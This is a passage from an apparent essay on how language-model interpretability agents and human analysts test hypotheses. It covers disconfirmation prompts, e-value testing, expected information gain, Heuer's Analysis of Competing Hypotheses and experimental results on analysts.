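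With the dual-goal prompt, the model had to give a Dax rule and a Med rule. With the opposites prompt, it had to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. The table gives averages across models.

| | Ordinary prompt | Dual goal | Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, six reasoning models | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Success, five other models | 19% | 13% | 25% |
| Ratio, six reasoning models | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
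| Ratio, five other models | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Jhaveri and colleagues' headline result is that the two prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average, but this covers only the reasoning models. Across all eleven models, the increase was from 32% to 39%. The reasoning models' gains were statistically clear. The other models did slightly better with the opposites prompt and somewhat worse with the dual-goal prompt. Qwen3-32B without thinking fell from 33% to 10% with the dual-goal prompt, and the only rules it found were those it guessed before running any test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, improved only from 73% to 78%, so the best models of late 2026 may have less to gain.

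The reasoning models' improvement with the dual-goal prompt also varied by type of rule. On rules about signs, such as "all negative", their average success rose from 14% to 72%. These rules made up less than a fifth of the games but accounted for about 70% of the overall gain. On rules about properties such as being prime or ending in 1, success fell from 65% to 57%. This roughly fits Gale and Ball's explanation, since "negative" has an obvious contrast, unlike "prime". But the opposites prompt, which should also benefit from an obvious contrast, raised success on the sign rules only to 26%.

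Models that ran a larger share of incompatible tests tended to succeed more often, but other results make it doubtful that the ratio itself is what matters. Thinking mode raised success while lowering the ratio in all three Qwen3 models, from 0.72 to 0.19 in Qwen3-14B. The opposites prompt improved QwQ-32B's success from 50% to 59% with almost no change in its ratio. Some prompts also made models reason at greater length, but this cannot explain all of the improvement, because the dual-goal prompt raised Qwen3-14B's success from 34% to 58% with almost the same number of tokens per turn.

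A smaller experiment suggests that having rivals to consider matters. Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and said that all the rules were equally likely. The models had five guesses and four tests. With the ordinary prompt, they succeeded in 69% to 79% of games. The opposites prompt more than doubled the ratio in the two larger models but raised their success by at most two percentage points, while the smallest model improved from 69% to 78%. Five random guesses from a list of twelve rules would succeed 42% of the time, so these rates are not comparable with those in the main experiment. Still, an agent that already has a list of good rivals may gain little from also being told to look for disconfirming evidence.

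### Training the habit into a model

A developer may prefer an agent that looks for contrary evidence without a special prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues recorded the tests that Qwen3 models chose when given the opposites prompt, and then trained models to make the same choices with the ordinary prompt. The training set contained 72,000 test turns from 1,600 games, whose rules differed from those in the final evaluation.

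The 32-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 41% to 64%, slightly above the 61% it reached with the opposites prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 21% to 35% when trained on its own tests, a gain that just missed statistical significance. When trained on the larger model's tests, it reached 44% if those tests came from the ordinary prompt and 59% if they came from the opposites prompt. A large part of the improvement to 59% therefore came from imitating a stronger model rather than from the opposites prompt.

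The researchers then tried the trained models on the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists invented to study how children reason about causes. Certain objects, called blickets, can turn on a machine when placed on it. The player must work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs all of them, at least one, or exactly one to turn on. The test is closer to circuit analysis than the number game is, because the player looks for the components that produce an effect.

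With the opposites prompt, average success among the reasoning models rose by nine percentage points, while the other models hardly changed. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode rose from 57% to 86%. Training on number games alone raised its success from 57% to 77%, so the habit transferred to a new task, though less effectively than a prompt written for that task. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of training on its own tests changed success only from 32% to 34%, which could easily be chance.

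On mathematics problems, the results were reversed. The models had up to five more attempts after being told that an answer was wrong. Training raised the smaller model's final accuracy from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another. The larger model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. This experiment measures whether a model can abandon an answer after being told it is wrong, which is easier than looking for the mistake unprompted. The experiment also lacked a comparison model trained on number games without the opposites prompt, so practice at long, multi-turn problems could explain some of the improvement.

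### Sampling explanations and eliminating them

Jhaveri and colleagues took their Blicket test from *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used a version for language models. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), agents in that study reliably recognised machines that work with any one blicket but failed on those that need several together. Adults have the same bias, while young children explore more evenly.

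GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy was to have the model explicitly sample many hypotheses and eliminate those that the evidence contradicts. An example with four objects shows why this can work. If the machine turns on when either any or all of the objects in some set are on it, there are 26 distinct hypotheses. When one object is placed on the machine, 8 hypotheses predict that it turns on and 18 that it stays off. Placing two objects splits the hypotheses 13 to 13, so either result eliminates half. The best test is the same whichever hypothesis the agent favours, so the agent doesn't have to decide which one to attack.

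The favoured hypothesis can still distort the search if the model samples mostly variations of it. An agent that lists only "any one of these" hypotheses cannot select an "all of these" hypothesis, however well it tests. If the evidence eliminates the whole list, the agent can at least tell that it must sample again. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, the common weakness of the systems tested so far is that none had shown it could revise its range of hypotheses when that range proved inadequate.

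### Controlling errors across a series of tests

Elimination is simple when a machine is either on or off. Activations and most scientific data are noisier, so an agent that runs enough tests will eventually get an impressive result by chance. If it runs ten tests of a false explanation and accepts the explanation as soon as one is significant at the 5% level, it will be wrong about 40% of the time.

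*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) presents POPPER, a system that tests a hypothesis in steps and sets a threshold α for the strength of the evidence.

1. A design agent proposes a test after reviewing the hypothesis, the dataset and the earlier tests.
2. A relevance checker scores how strongly the test bears on the hypothesis, and the system drops tests that score too low.
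3. An execution agent runs the test. If the test fails to run, the agent can retry a fixed number of times before the system records it as a failure.
4. The system combines the results of the successful tests and continues until the evidence passes the threshold or it reaches the maximum number of tests.

E-values are a standard way to combine results from tests run one after another. The null hypothesis is what would be true if the explanation were wrong. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against it. One way to calculate an e-value from a p-value is e = 1 / (2√p). The agent multiplies the e-values and accepts the explanation if the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate.

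Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25. The e-values are 5, 2.5 and 1, and their product is 12.5, which is below the threshold of 20, so the agent continues. If a fourth test gives 0.04, the product rises to 31.25 and the agent can stop. When the explanation is false, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the agent checks after every test and then decides whether to run another.

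That guarantee holds only if each test has a null hypothesis that would be true whenever the explanation is false. Suppose that B is correct and the feature responds to recorded evidence of any kind. An agent that favours A, which says the feature responds to the word "video", compares sentences about police videos with random sentences. The feature responds much more strongly to the police videos, so the e-value is very large and the agent accepts A. But B predicts the same difference, so the result doesn't favour A over B. If the agent compared each police video sentence with a copy in which "footage" replaced "video", B would predict no difference and the guarantee would apply. In POPPER, avoiding this mistake depends on the design agent and the relevance checker, whose judgement could be biased too.

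Each e-value must also be valid given everything the agent has already seen. The agent can use earlier results to decide what to test next, but it cannot find a pattern in a set of sentences and then count those sentences as new evidence for it. It may rerun a program that crashed, but not a test because its result was disappointing. Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the risk of accepting a false explanation. The agent may still miss a true one because its tests are too weak or it runs out of tests.

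### When disconfirmation should not come first

Under Bayes' rule, the order of results doesn't affect the final belief, so asking for disconfirmation first can help an unbiased agent only by changing which tests it runs later or when it stops. Sometimes it leads the agent to choose worse tests or stop at a worse time.

A strict rule could waste tests on an explanation that is completely wrong. Suppose an agent had to begin with five negative tests of "on", the mistaken label for the feature that responds to television nouns. Unless one of its sentences happened to mention television, the feature would not activate in any of the tests, as the label predicts. A single positive test would have cast doubt on the label.

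An agent may also need a success before it can design a good negative test. Suppose the Blicket machine has eight objects and turns on only when two particular ones, the blickets, are both present. A player who puts all eight on will see it turn on, but most hypotheses predict this, so it rules out few of them. The player can then remove one object at a time, and the machine will turn off only when a blicket is missing. The player could not have designed these near misses without first finding a combination that worked.

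Noise is a more serious problem, because an agent that looks for contrary results will find some even when its explanation is true. Suppose again that odd wording makes each prediction of a true explanation fail one time in ten. An agent that drops its explanation at the first contrary result has a 35% chance of keeping a true explanation through ten tests. If it repeats each failed test and drops the explanation only after a second failure, that chance rises to 90%, and it runs about one extra test for every ten. This assumes that the second failure is independent of the first.

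People do not always balance replication with attempts at disconfirmation. *How the possibility of error affects falsification* (Gorman, 1986) studied groups who knew that some of their results might be wrong. In about 40% of cases, the groups correctly recognised that there were no errors, but they had spent so long repeating experiments that they failed to test their hypotheses properly. The few successful groups combined disconfirmation with replication. People can also use the possibility of error as an excuse to "immunize hypotheses against disconfirmation", as *Error, Falsification and Scientific Inference* (1989) puts it.

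When a prediction fails, an interpretability agent has to test the same prediction again with a different sentence to find out whether the wording caused the failure. A fixed network normally gives the same activation for the same sentence, so rerunning the original sentence can reveal only a fault in the tools.

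## Diagnostic evidence and the matrix analysts use to find it

An agent can search hard for evidence against its explanation and still learn nothing if the results it finds are equally probable under all the rival explanations. Diagnostic evidence is a result that is much more probable under one explanation than under another. Intelligence analysts use a matrix to identify diagnostic evidence in the reports they already have, and statisticians have a formula for choosing the tests most likely to produce it.

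### Comparing two probabilities

The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule measures how diagnostic a result is. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book for CIA analysts, gives the example of a high temperature. It is good evidence that a patient is ill, but many illnesses cause it, so it hardly helps a doctor tell them apart.

Crupi et al. (2009) point out that a result can also support an explanation that made it improbable, as long as the result was even less probable under the alternative. Suppose a feature for recorded evidence would respond to a sentence about a music video one time in five, and a feature for police proceedings would respond one time in twenty. A response would be unlikely under either explanation, but it would favour recorded evidence by four to one.

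People often look at only one of the two probabilities, a mistake that Doherty and three colleagues named pseudodiagnosticity in 1979. Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 167 students in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity* (1981). Each student imagined finding a pot from either Coral Island or Shell Island that had a wide mouth and a curved handle. They could make two phone calls to the islands' museums, and each call gave the percentage of one island's pots that had one of those two features.

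The only useful choice was to ask about the same characteristic on both islands, but most students asked about both characteristics on one island. On the first problem, a student who asked only about Coral Island learned that 61% of its pots had wide mouths and 52% had curved handles, which seems to point to Coral. The figures for Shell Island were 66% and 58%, so both characteristics slightly favoured Shell.

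Telling students whether they had named the right island did little to correct the habit. On the fourth problem, 67% of those who received only this feedback still chose a worthless pair of figures. All 41 students who had chosen a worthless pair on the third problem but happened to name the right island chose another worthless pair on the fourth. Another group had to uncover a third figure after each answer, so they always saw both islands' figures for one characteristic. The share of this group choosing a useful pair rose from 26% to 71%. An agent trained only on whether its final explanations are right could similarly learn to repeat bad tests that happened to precede good answers.

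Expertise does not seem to prevent the mistake. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment with 65 advanced medical students. The students knew how common a rash was in one disease and could uncover one of three other figures. Only 11 chose to see how common the rash was in the other disease on both of two problems. About seven would have done so by choosing at random.

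One objection is that people may assume the two percentages add up to 100, so that they could work out the second from the first. Doherty and his co-authors told 155 students that the figures need not add up to 100. The effect remained, though they concluded that the assumption may have contributed to earlier results. *Illusory Diagnosticity and Preference Hierarchy Under Numerically Opaque Stimulus Conditions* (Anderson and Doherty, 2023) reports three further studies designed to avoid such objections, in which people still tended to seek non-diagnostic information.

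People do much better when they can see both probabilities. In an experiment by Skov and Sherman, which the 1996 paper also reviews, people had to determine whether an invisible creature was a Glom or a Fizo. They knew, for example, that 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wore hula hoops, while 68% of Gloms and 72% of Fizos had gills. Most people chose questions like the one about hula hoops. The 1996 paper measures a question's value by its expected likelihood ratio, which is the larger probability divided by the smaller, averaged over the possible answers. If Gloms and Fizos are equally common, this is 2.8 for hula hoops and 1.1 for gills. A value of 1 would mean the question was useless.

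When an interpretability agent writes "activated, as predicted" beside a result, it records how well one explanation predicted that result. Usually, nothing requires it to check how well the rival explanations would have predicted the same result.

### The "video" feature in numbers

Take the feature that responds to "police released the video", and suppose that the agent gives explanation A, the word "video", a probability of 0.60. It gives 0.25 to B, recorded evidence of any kind, and 0.15 to C, legal or police proceedings. It then runs three tests:

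- another sentence about a police video, which activates the feature;
- a sentence about a band's music video, which does not;
- a sentence about a woman who secretly taped a family quarrel, which does.

The probabilities of activation in this table are invented for illustration.

| | A: "video" | B: recorded evidence | C: proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
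| Chance that the police video activates the feature | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability after it does | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Chance that the music video activates the feature | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Probability after it does not | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Chance that the family tape activates the feature | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability after it does | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

The police video changes nothing, because all three explanations made activation equally probable.

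For the music video, the agent needs the probability of no activation, which is 0.1 under A, 0.8 under B and 0.95 under C. Multiplying these by the current probabilities gives 0.06, 0.20 and 0.1425. Dividing each product by their total, 0.4025, gives 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35. The result favours B over A by 8 to 1, but it barely separates B from C. The family tape separates them, since activation is nine times as probable under B as under C, and 18 times as probable under B as under A.

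### Ranking tests before running them

The agent has to choose a test before it knows the result. The usual measure of a test's value is its expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits to Lindley in 1956. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the explanations, and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when one explanation is certain and 1 bit when two are equally probable. The expected information gain of a test is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the test, with each possible result weighted by its probability:

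EIG = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) explains that the average is necessary because the actual gain depends on an answer that isn't known yet. The music video shows how much the actual gain can differ from the average. If the video activates the feature, the agent's uncertainty falls from 1.35 bits to 0.51. If it doesn't, the uncertainty rises slightly, to 1.44 bits, because the agent has lost its leading explanation and has no clear replacement. The test is still a good one in that case, but an agent that judged its tests by whether they left it more certain would learn to avoid tests like it.

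| Test | Expected gain at the start | Expected gain after the music video fails to activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Another police video | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A music video | 0.47 bits | 0.28 bits (a new sentence) |
| The family tape | 0.48 bits | 0.56 bits |

At the start, the music video and the family tape are about equally useful inputs. Once the agent has run the music video, the family tape is twice as useful as another music video. By the same calculation, near misses are useful because rival explanations tend to disagree on them.

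A test is informative only if its result depends on which explanation is true, so an uncertain result is not enough. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the game of 20 Questions, in which a player has to identify a famous person. "European?" is a good question because the candidates split fairly evenly and each has a clear answer. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" is also uncertain, but it would be almost as uncertain if the player knew who the person was. The expected gain is 0.80 bits for the first question and 0.01 for the second. Similarly, an ambiguous sentence that would activate the feature half the time under every explanation can't help an analyst choose between them.

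The formula is neutral between confirming and refuting an explanation, but it uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be biased. If the agent began with 98% confidence in A and split the rest between B and C in the same proportions as before, the music video would have an expected gain of only 0.04 bits, giving the agent an apparently rigorous reason to stop testing.

### Heuer's eight steps

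Heuer developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a procedure that involves no arithmetic beyond counting, for difficult questions where the evidence is incomplete and sometimes deceptive.

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who have different perspectives.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything that should be visible if a hypothesis were true but is missing.
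3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it.
4. Refine the matrix. Add, merge or reword hypotheses, and move evidence that doesn't distinguish between them to a separate list.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
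6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not just the winner.
8. Name future observations that would show that events are taking a different course.

The three tests of the "video" feature give this matrix:

| Result | A: "video" | B: recorded evidence | C: proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
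| Police video activates the feature | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Music video does not | inconsistent | consistent | consistent |
| Family tape does | inconsistent | consistent | inconsistent |
| Inconsistencies | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth step removes the police video, since every explanation is consistent with it. The agent should keep a record of the result, because it could count against an explanation that somebody adds later, such as "private conversations". The remaining rows rank B first, C second and A last, the same order as the probabilities.

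Heuer argued that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it and look no further if it does. They overlook that most of this evidence would also support other answers. Most people also can't compare several hypotheses with every item of evidence in their heads, so he wanted analysts to write the comparison down. Working across the rows of the matrix keeps an analyst from collecting support for one hypothesis at a time, as the third figure did for the students with the pot.

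Heuer also distinguished a disproved hypothesis from one that merely lacks evidence. In 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no sign that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, but India then tested one. Heuer argued that ACH would have included the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding its preparations. Analysts would expect to see no signs under that hypothesis too, so seeing none was poor evidence against it. Likewise, an agent that reports that a feature "shows no response to legal language" should check whether the few sentences it tried would have activated a legal-language feature.

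Heuer called the count a rough ranking and wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." If an analyst disagrees with the matrix, she has probably left out something that influences her and should add it. Other people can also use the completed matrix to find the exact cell on which they disagree. Heuer did not promise correct answers, but he thought the procedure improved the odds of getting one. Experiments with analysts are needed to test whether it does.

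### What the count keeps and what it loses

Counting inconsistencies ranks explanations in the same order as Bayes' rule if three conditions hold, but it can go wrong otherwise. The explanations must start out equally probable, and the results must be independent given each explanation. Every "consistent" cell must also stand for the same probability, and every "inconsistent" cell for the same lower probability. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, each inconsistency divides an explanation's probability by nine relative to any rival consistent with that result. The matrix above would then give B 89%, C 10% and A 1%, which is close to the full calculation.

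The matrix doesn't include prior probabilities. If an agent had good reason before the test to think A was 20 times as probable as B, it should still prefer A after the music video fails to activate the feature. But the matrix would show one inconsistency for A and none for B, so B would rank higher.

The count also ignores how strong each result is. The family tape favours B over A by 18 to 1. Suppose two vaguely worded sentences each favour A over B by 2 to 1, and the agent marks both as inconsistent with B. B now has two inconsistencies and A has one, but the three results together still favour B by 4.5 to 1. Some versions of ACH improve on this by using a scale from −2 to 2, but they add up only the negative scores.

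Ignoring support is most harmful when one of the explanations is vague. Suppose one explanation is that the feature responds to "various words, depending on context", which gives every result a probability of about 0.5, so no result is clearly inconsistent with it. If a precise explanation gives each of ten independent results a probability of 0.9, and all ten occur, neither explanation has any inconsistencies, but the likelihood ratio favours the precise one by more than 350 to 1.

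Finally, the total depends on how finely the agent divides its evidence. If it writes ten paraphrases of the music-video sentence and none activates the feature, ten inconsistencies count against A. But they may all have the same cause, such as a separate feature that activates instead whenever the subject is music. The ten results would then be little more evidence than one. A Bayesian calculation that treats them as independent makes this mistake far worse, because multiplying ten ratios of 8 gives odds of about a billion to one. The agent has to estimate how probable the tenth result was given the other nine, or else count the paraphrases as one test.

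Heuer himself suggested a remedy for some of these faults, which is to replace each mark with the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. This also defines "consistent", which the marks leave open. Multiplying the probabilities in each column together, and then by the hypothesis's prior probability, gives 0.0027 for A, 0.162 for B and 0.0128 for C. Dividing each result by their total applies Bayes' rule and gives the final probabilities in the earlier table.

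*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) describes another version of ACH, in which analysts rate the credibility and relevance of each item of evidence before assessing its consistency with each hypothesis. An interpretability agent could give a low credibility rating to a test image that didn't come out as intended, or to a sentence with odd wording.

The matrix also assumes that only one hypothesis is true, which is often wrong for features. A polysemantic feature might respond both to the word "video" and to court hearings, so some of the evidence will be inconsistent with either explanation alone. The agent can add a column for the combination, but only if it thinks of that possibility. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) makes the related criticism that ACH leaves analysts to judge unaided how hypotheses interact and when the evidence is strong enough to commit to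 one. It proposes a formal rule for each judgement.

Developers have already turned ACH into instructions for language models. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, includes ACH as one of several written skills and uses its original three marks rather than probabilities. Another skill is an instruction to start from the facts that best distinguish between explanations.

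### Whether language models can supply the probabilities

Both the numerical matrix and the formula for expected gain require the probability of each result under each explanation. An interpretability agent has to get these probabilities from a language model, usually the one it runs on.

Choudhury and colleagues had language models play 20 Questions using a method that depends on such probabilities. On each turn, the model lists possible answers, and the program removes any that conflict with the replies so far. The model then proposes questions and estimates how each remaining answer would reply to them. The program calculates each question's expected gain and asks the one with the highest. The researchers also tested versions of the method with one part changed. This table averages their results over six models, including GPT-4o, and three categories of target.

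| Method | Targets found |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71% |
| Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer | 58% |
| Asking for the probability of each target given the reply | 42% |
| No check of the targets against earlier replies | 27% |
| Asking the model directly for a good question | 30% |

The comparison between 71% and 42% matters most here because it shows that the models were much more useful when they estimated the probability of a reply given a target than the probability of a target given a reply. Choudhury and colleagues argue that a model can express its uncertainty much better over a few possible replies than over a huge number of possible targets. An activation that is either present or absent also has few possible outcomes, so the same reasoning should apply to an interpretability agent. The agent should estimate how probable activation is if B is true, then use Bayes'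 rule to calculate the probability of B.

The 27% reflects how poorly these models tracked evidence on their own. They regularly suggested targets that contradicted earlier replies, and were too confident in a few favourites. The program therefore gave every surviving target the same probability. Equal probabilities would also protect an agent that started with 98% confidence in A, but would discard any good reasons for that confidence.

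In detection scoring, a language model already answers nearly the right question, but the grading model did badly with Parkhamchuk and Payne's careful human explanations. If an agent's estimates had the same weakness, the calculation would count against a careful explanation that was hard to apply.

Newer models also misjudge how much a result should count. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* gave models a biological hypothesis and a series of real experimental results, and asked for a probability after each one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. All the models overreacted to new results, which the researchers measured with a slope. A slope of 1 means that updates are the right size, and 0.5 means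 that they are twice as large as they should be on a logarithmic scale. The slopes ranged from 0.13, for an untrained Qwen3 model answering without reasoning, to 0.89, for a model the researchers had trained to give accurate probabilities.

With a slope of 0.5, an estimated likelihood ratio of 8 corresponds to a true ratio of only about 2.8. Correcting every ratio in the "video" example this way would lower B from 91% to 71%. B would still be the best explanation, but the agent would have a good reason to run another test. Judging whether a sentence is about recorded evidence is probably easier than predicting a drug's effect on a gene, so an interpretability agent may do better. A developer could check this by comparing the agent's estimates with the activations of targets whose behaviour is already known.

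### Whether they can choose informative experiments

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo in a version of Zendo, a game in which players build scenes from coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule. The model was good at proposing and revising rules, but its experiments were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers therefore had it propose experiments that would support or refute each rule in a small pool, and used expected information gain to choose among them. After seven experiments, this system judged an average of 6.6 out of eight new scenes correctly, compared with 5.3 for people, 4.6 for a language model playing by itself, and 4 for guessing.

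The system got its best results by assuming that every rule held without exception. The assumption was true in that game, but it would be unsafe with activations, which are noisier.

Choosing well among tests seems to be hard even when good tests are already on the list. In 20 Questions, Choudhury and colleagues showed the models the same candidate questions and asked them to pick the most informative. The models found 39% of targets, compared with 71% when the program did the calculation. Models from 2026 showed a similar gap on the biology benchmark. The best prompted model's first experiment yielded 0.06 bits of information, compared with 0.02 for a random choice and about 0.15 for explicit calculation. The model trained to give accurate probabilities was no better than the others when simply asked to choose, so its accuracy helped only when a program used its probabilities in the formula.

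That advantage may be smaller than it looks. The researchers used versions of the same trained model both to choose experiments and to measure the information gained, which favours the formula. When they measured how quickly belief in the correct answer grew, the formula only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5. In one of the three areas of biology, the two were tied even on information gained. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may choose better experiments without help.

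Another approach is to train the model to imitate a program that does the calculation. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, built such a program and trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on its choices. In one task, the model had to work out three hidden logic circuits by testing up to 18 of 24 possible inputs. It never identified all three before training, but did so in 93% of cases afterwards. Models trained on queries chosen by the program consistently did better than those trained on random queries. Using a much larger language model as the teacher instead of the program also gave clearly worse results.

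The trained skill did not transfer to a new kind of task. The rules of the puzzle also let the program list every possible circuit in advance, which no interpretability agent can do.

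## What experiments with analysts found

Intelligence agencies adopted Heuer's matrix with very little testing. ACH is the best known of the structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to make analysts' reasoning explicit and less biased. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons, a 2004 American law required analysts to use such techniques, and Britain made similar reforms. Most experiments have found that using ACH makes little difference to people's judgments, and a few have found that it does slight harm.

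### A battleship explosion

Some evidence suggested that analysts needed help. In 1989, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner asked pairs of army intelligence analysts which of three routes an enemy would take, and then gave them 45 reports. Nine reports supported each of the two most likely routes and 27 were neutral. The evidence was therefore balanced, but the analysts' confidence in their first choice was generally high and tended to rise. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary, but gave them less weight and sometimes interpreted them as deception.

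Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tried to repeat this result and test whether ACH would weaken the bias. (Later work usually cites the journal version, Lehner and colleagues, 2008.) Their 24 volunteers worked for a large research company, and 12 had experience as intelligence analysts. They judged three explanations for a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa: a crewman rammed the powder too hard, static electricity ignited it, or the gun captain planted a device. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and, after each round, divided 100 points among the explanations. Half of them learned ACH from a tutorial and scored each item against each explanation as they read it. The others just read the evidence and did this scoring at the end.

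The first two rounds of evidence favoured ramming and sabotage, and the last two counted against both. Static electricity should have finished ahead by the researchers' ratings, but ramming had the highest average in both groups. The average for static electricity rose from 22.9 to 31.6 points with Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and fell from 30.2 to 28.5 without it. Participants varied so much that this difference between the groups could be due to chance. Ramming's lead may not be a sign of anchoring, because the participants could have disagreed with the researchers about how strong the later evidence was.

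To measure confirmation bias, Cheikes and colleagues correlated each person's confidence in an explanation after one round with how much support the person saw for it in the next. The correlation was 0.36 without ACH and 0.28 with it, not a significant difference. The results differed greatly when the researchers separated people by experience.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as an analyst | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
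| Experience as an analyst | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

ACH seems to have removed most of the bias in people with no experience, but it had no detectable effect on analysts. The bias was mostly in how much weight people gave the evidence. They disagreed with the researchers about whether relevant evidence supported or contradicted a hypothesis in only 14 of 984 ratings. But they gave an item a 2 when it supported their favoured hypothesis and a 1 or 0 when comparable evidence supported a rival.

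The correlation of 0.77 comes from only five people. The significance test treated each person's nine pairs of ratings as separate observations, and the researchers had not recruited participants with this comparison in mind. The correlation can also arise without bias, because someone who finds static electricity physically plausible may reasonably see more support for it in both the early and the late evidence. The group without ACH scored the evidence only at the end, so timing could explain part of the difference. The researchers checked for this only among the experienced analysts and found no sign of it there.

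### Four tribes and a known answer

Nobody has conclusively established what caused the Iowa explosion, so the experiment could not show whether ACH makes people more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem whose answer can be calculated. A captured man belongs to one of four tribes, which make up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts knew which of 12 characteristics the man had and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, so he most likely belongs to the third tribe.

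Half of the analysts had just completed half a day of ACH training and had to work through the method's eight steps in writing. The other half could use any method. Some of their answers did not show enough working to assess, so the totals in the table vary.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 characteristics | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
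| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH group was more thorough but no more accurate, and neither group did much better than the one in four expected from guessing. Few ACH users considered the tribes' sizes, possibly because the matrix doesn't include prior probabilities.

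The analysts also answered a questionnaire, and its results appeared separately in 2018. The probabilities they gave for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% without ACH and 177% with it. Their average error per tribe was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither is evidence that ACH helped.

One result did strongly favour ACH. Analysts rated how useful each characteristic was for identifying the man's tribe, and their ratings had an average correlation with a standard measure of usefulness of 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the other group. Yet the ACH users who rated the evidence best were no more accurate about the tribe than other ACH users, while in the other group better ratings went with better accuracy. The matrix may have helped analysts see which evidence mattered but been a poor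 way to combine it.

### Evidence in words instead of numbers

Real intelligence reports rarely give exact percentages. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel therefore described the evidence in words such as "likely" and in the letter-and-number codes that agencies use to grade informants. They asked 227 university-educated Canadians, none of them analysts, whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. Each case had three pieces of evidence. One group worked through ACH on screen, and the other used no particular technique.

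These cases had no correct answer, so the researchers tested whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another. Participants had said beforehand what probability they attached to each word and code, and the researchers used these figures to calculate what each person should have concluded under Bayes' rule. The judgments agreed with that calculation about which hypothesis was likelier 65% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. People were far too cautious, with or without ACH. Their judgments, rescaled to add up to 100%, averaged 13 percentage points from an even chance, while their own figures justified 33.

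The six cases formed three mirror-image pairs, with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped, so a consistent person would swap the probabilities too. Participants' judgments departed from this standard by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

The ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If a person thinks an informant is right half the time, the informant's claim should count equally for both hypotheses. In the matrices, such claims still favoured the hypothesis the informant had named, with about 32% of the effect of a claim certain to be true. Several worthless reports could therefore outweigh a good one. Karvetski and Mandel did not collect these ratings from the group without ACH, so people in that group may do the same.

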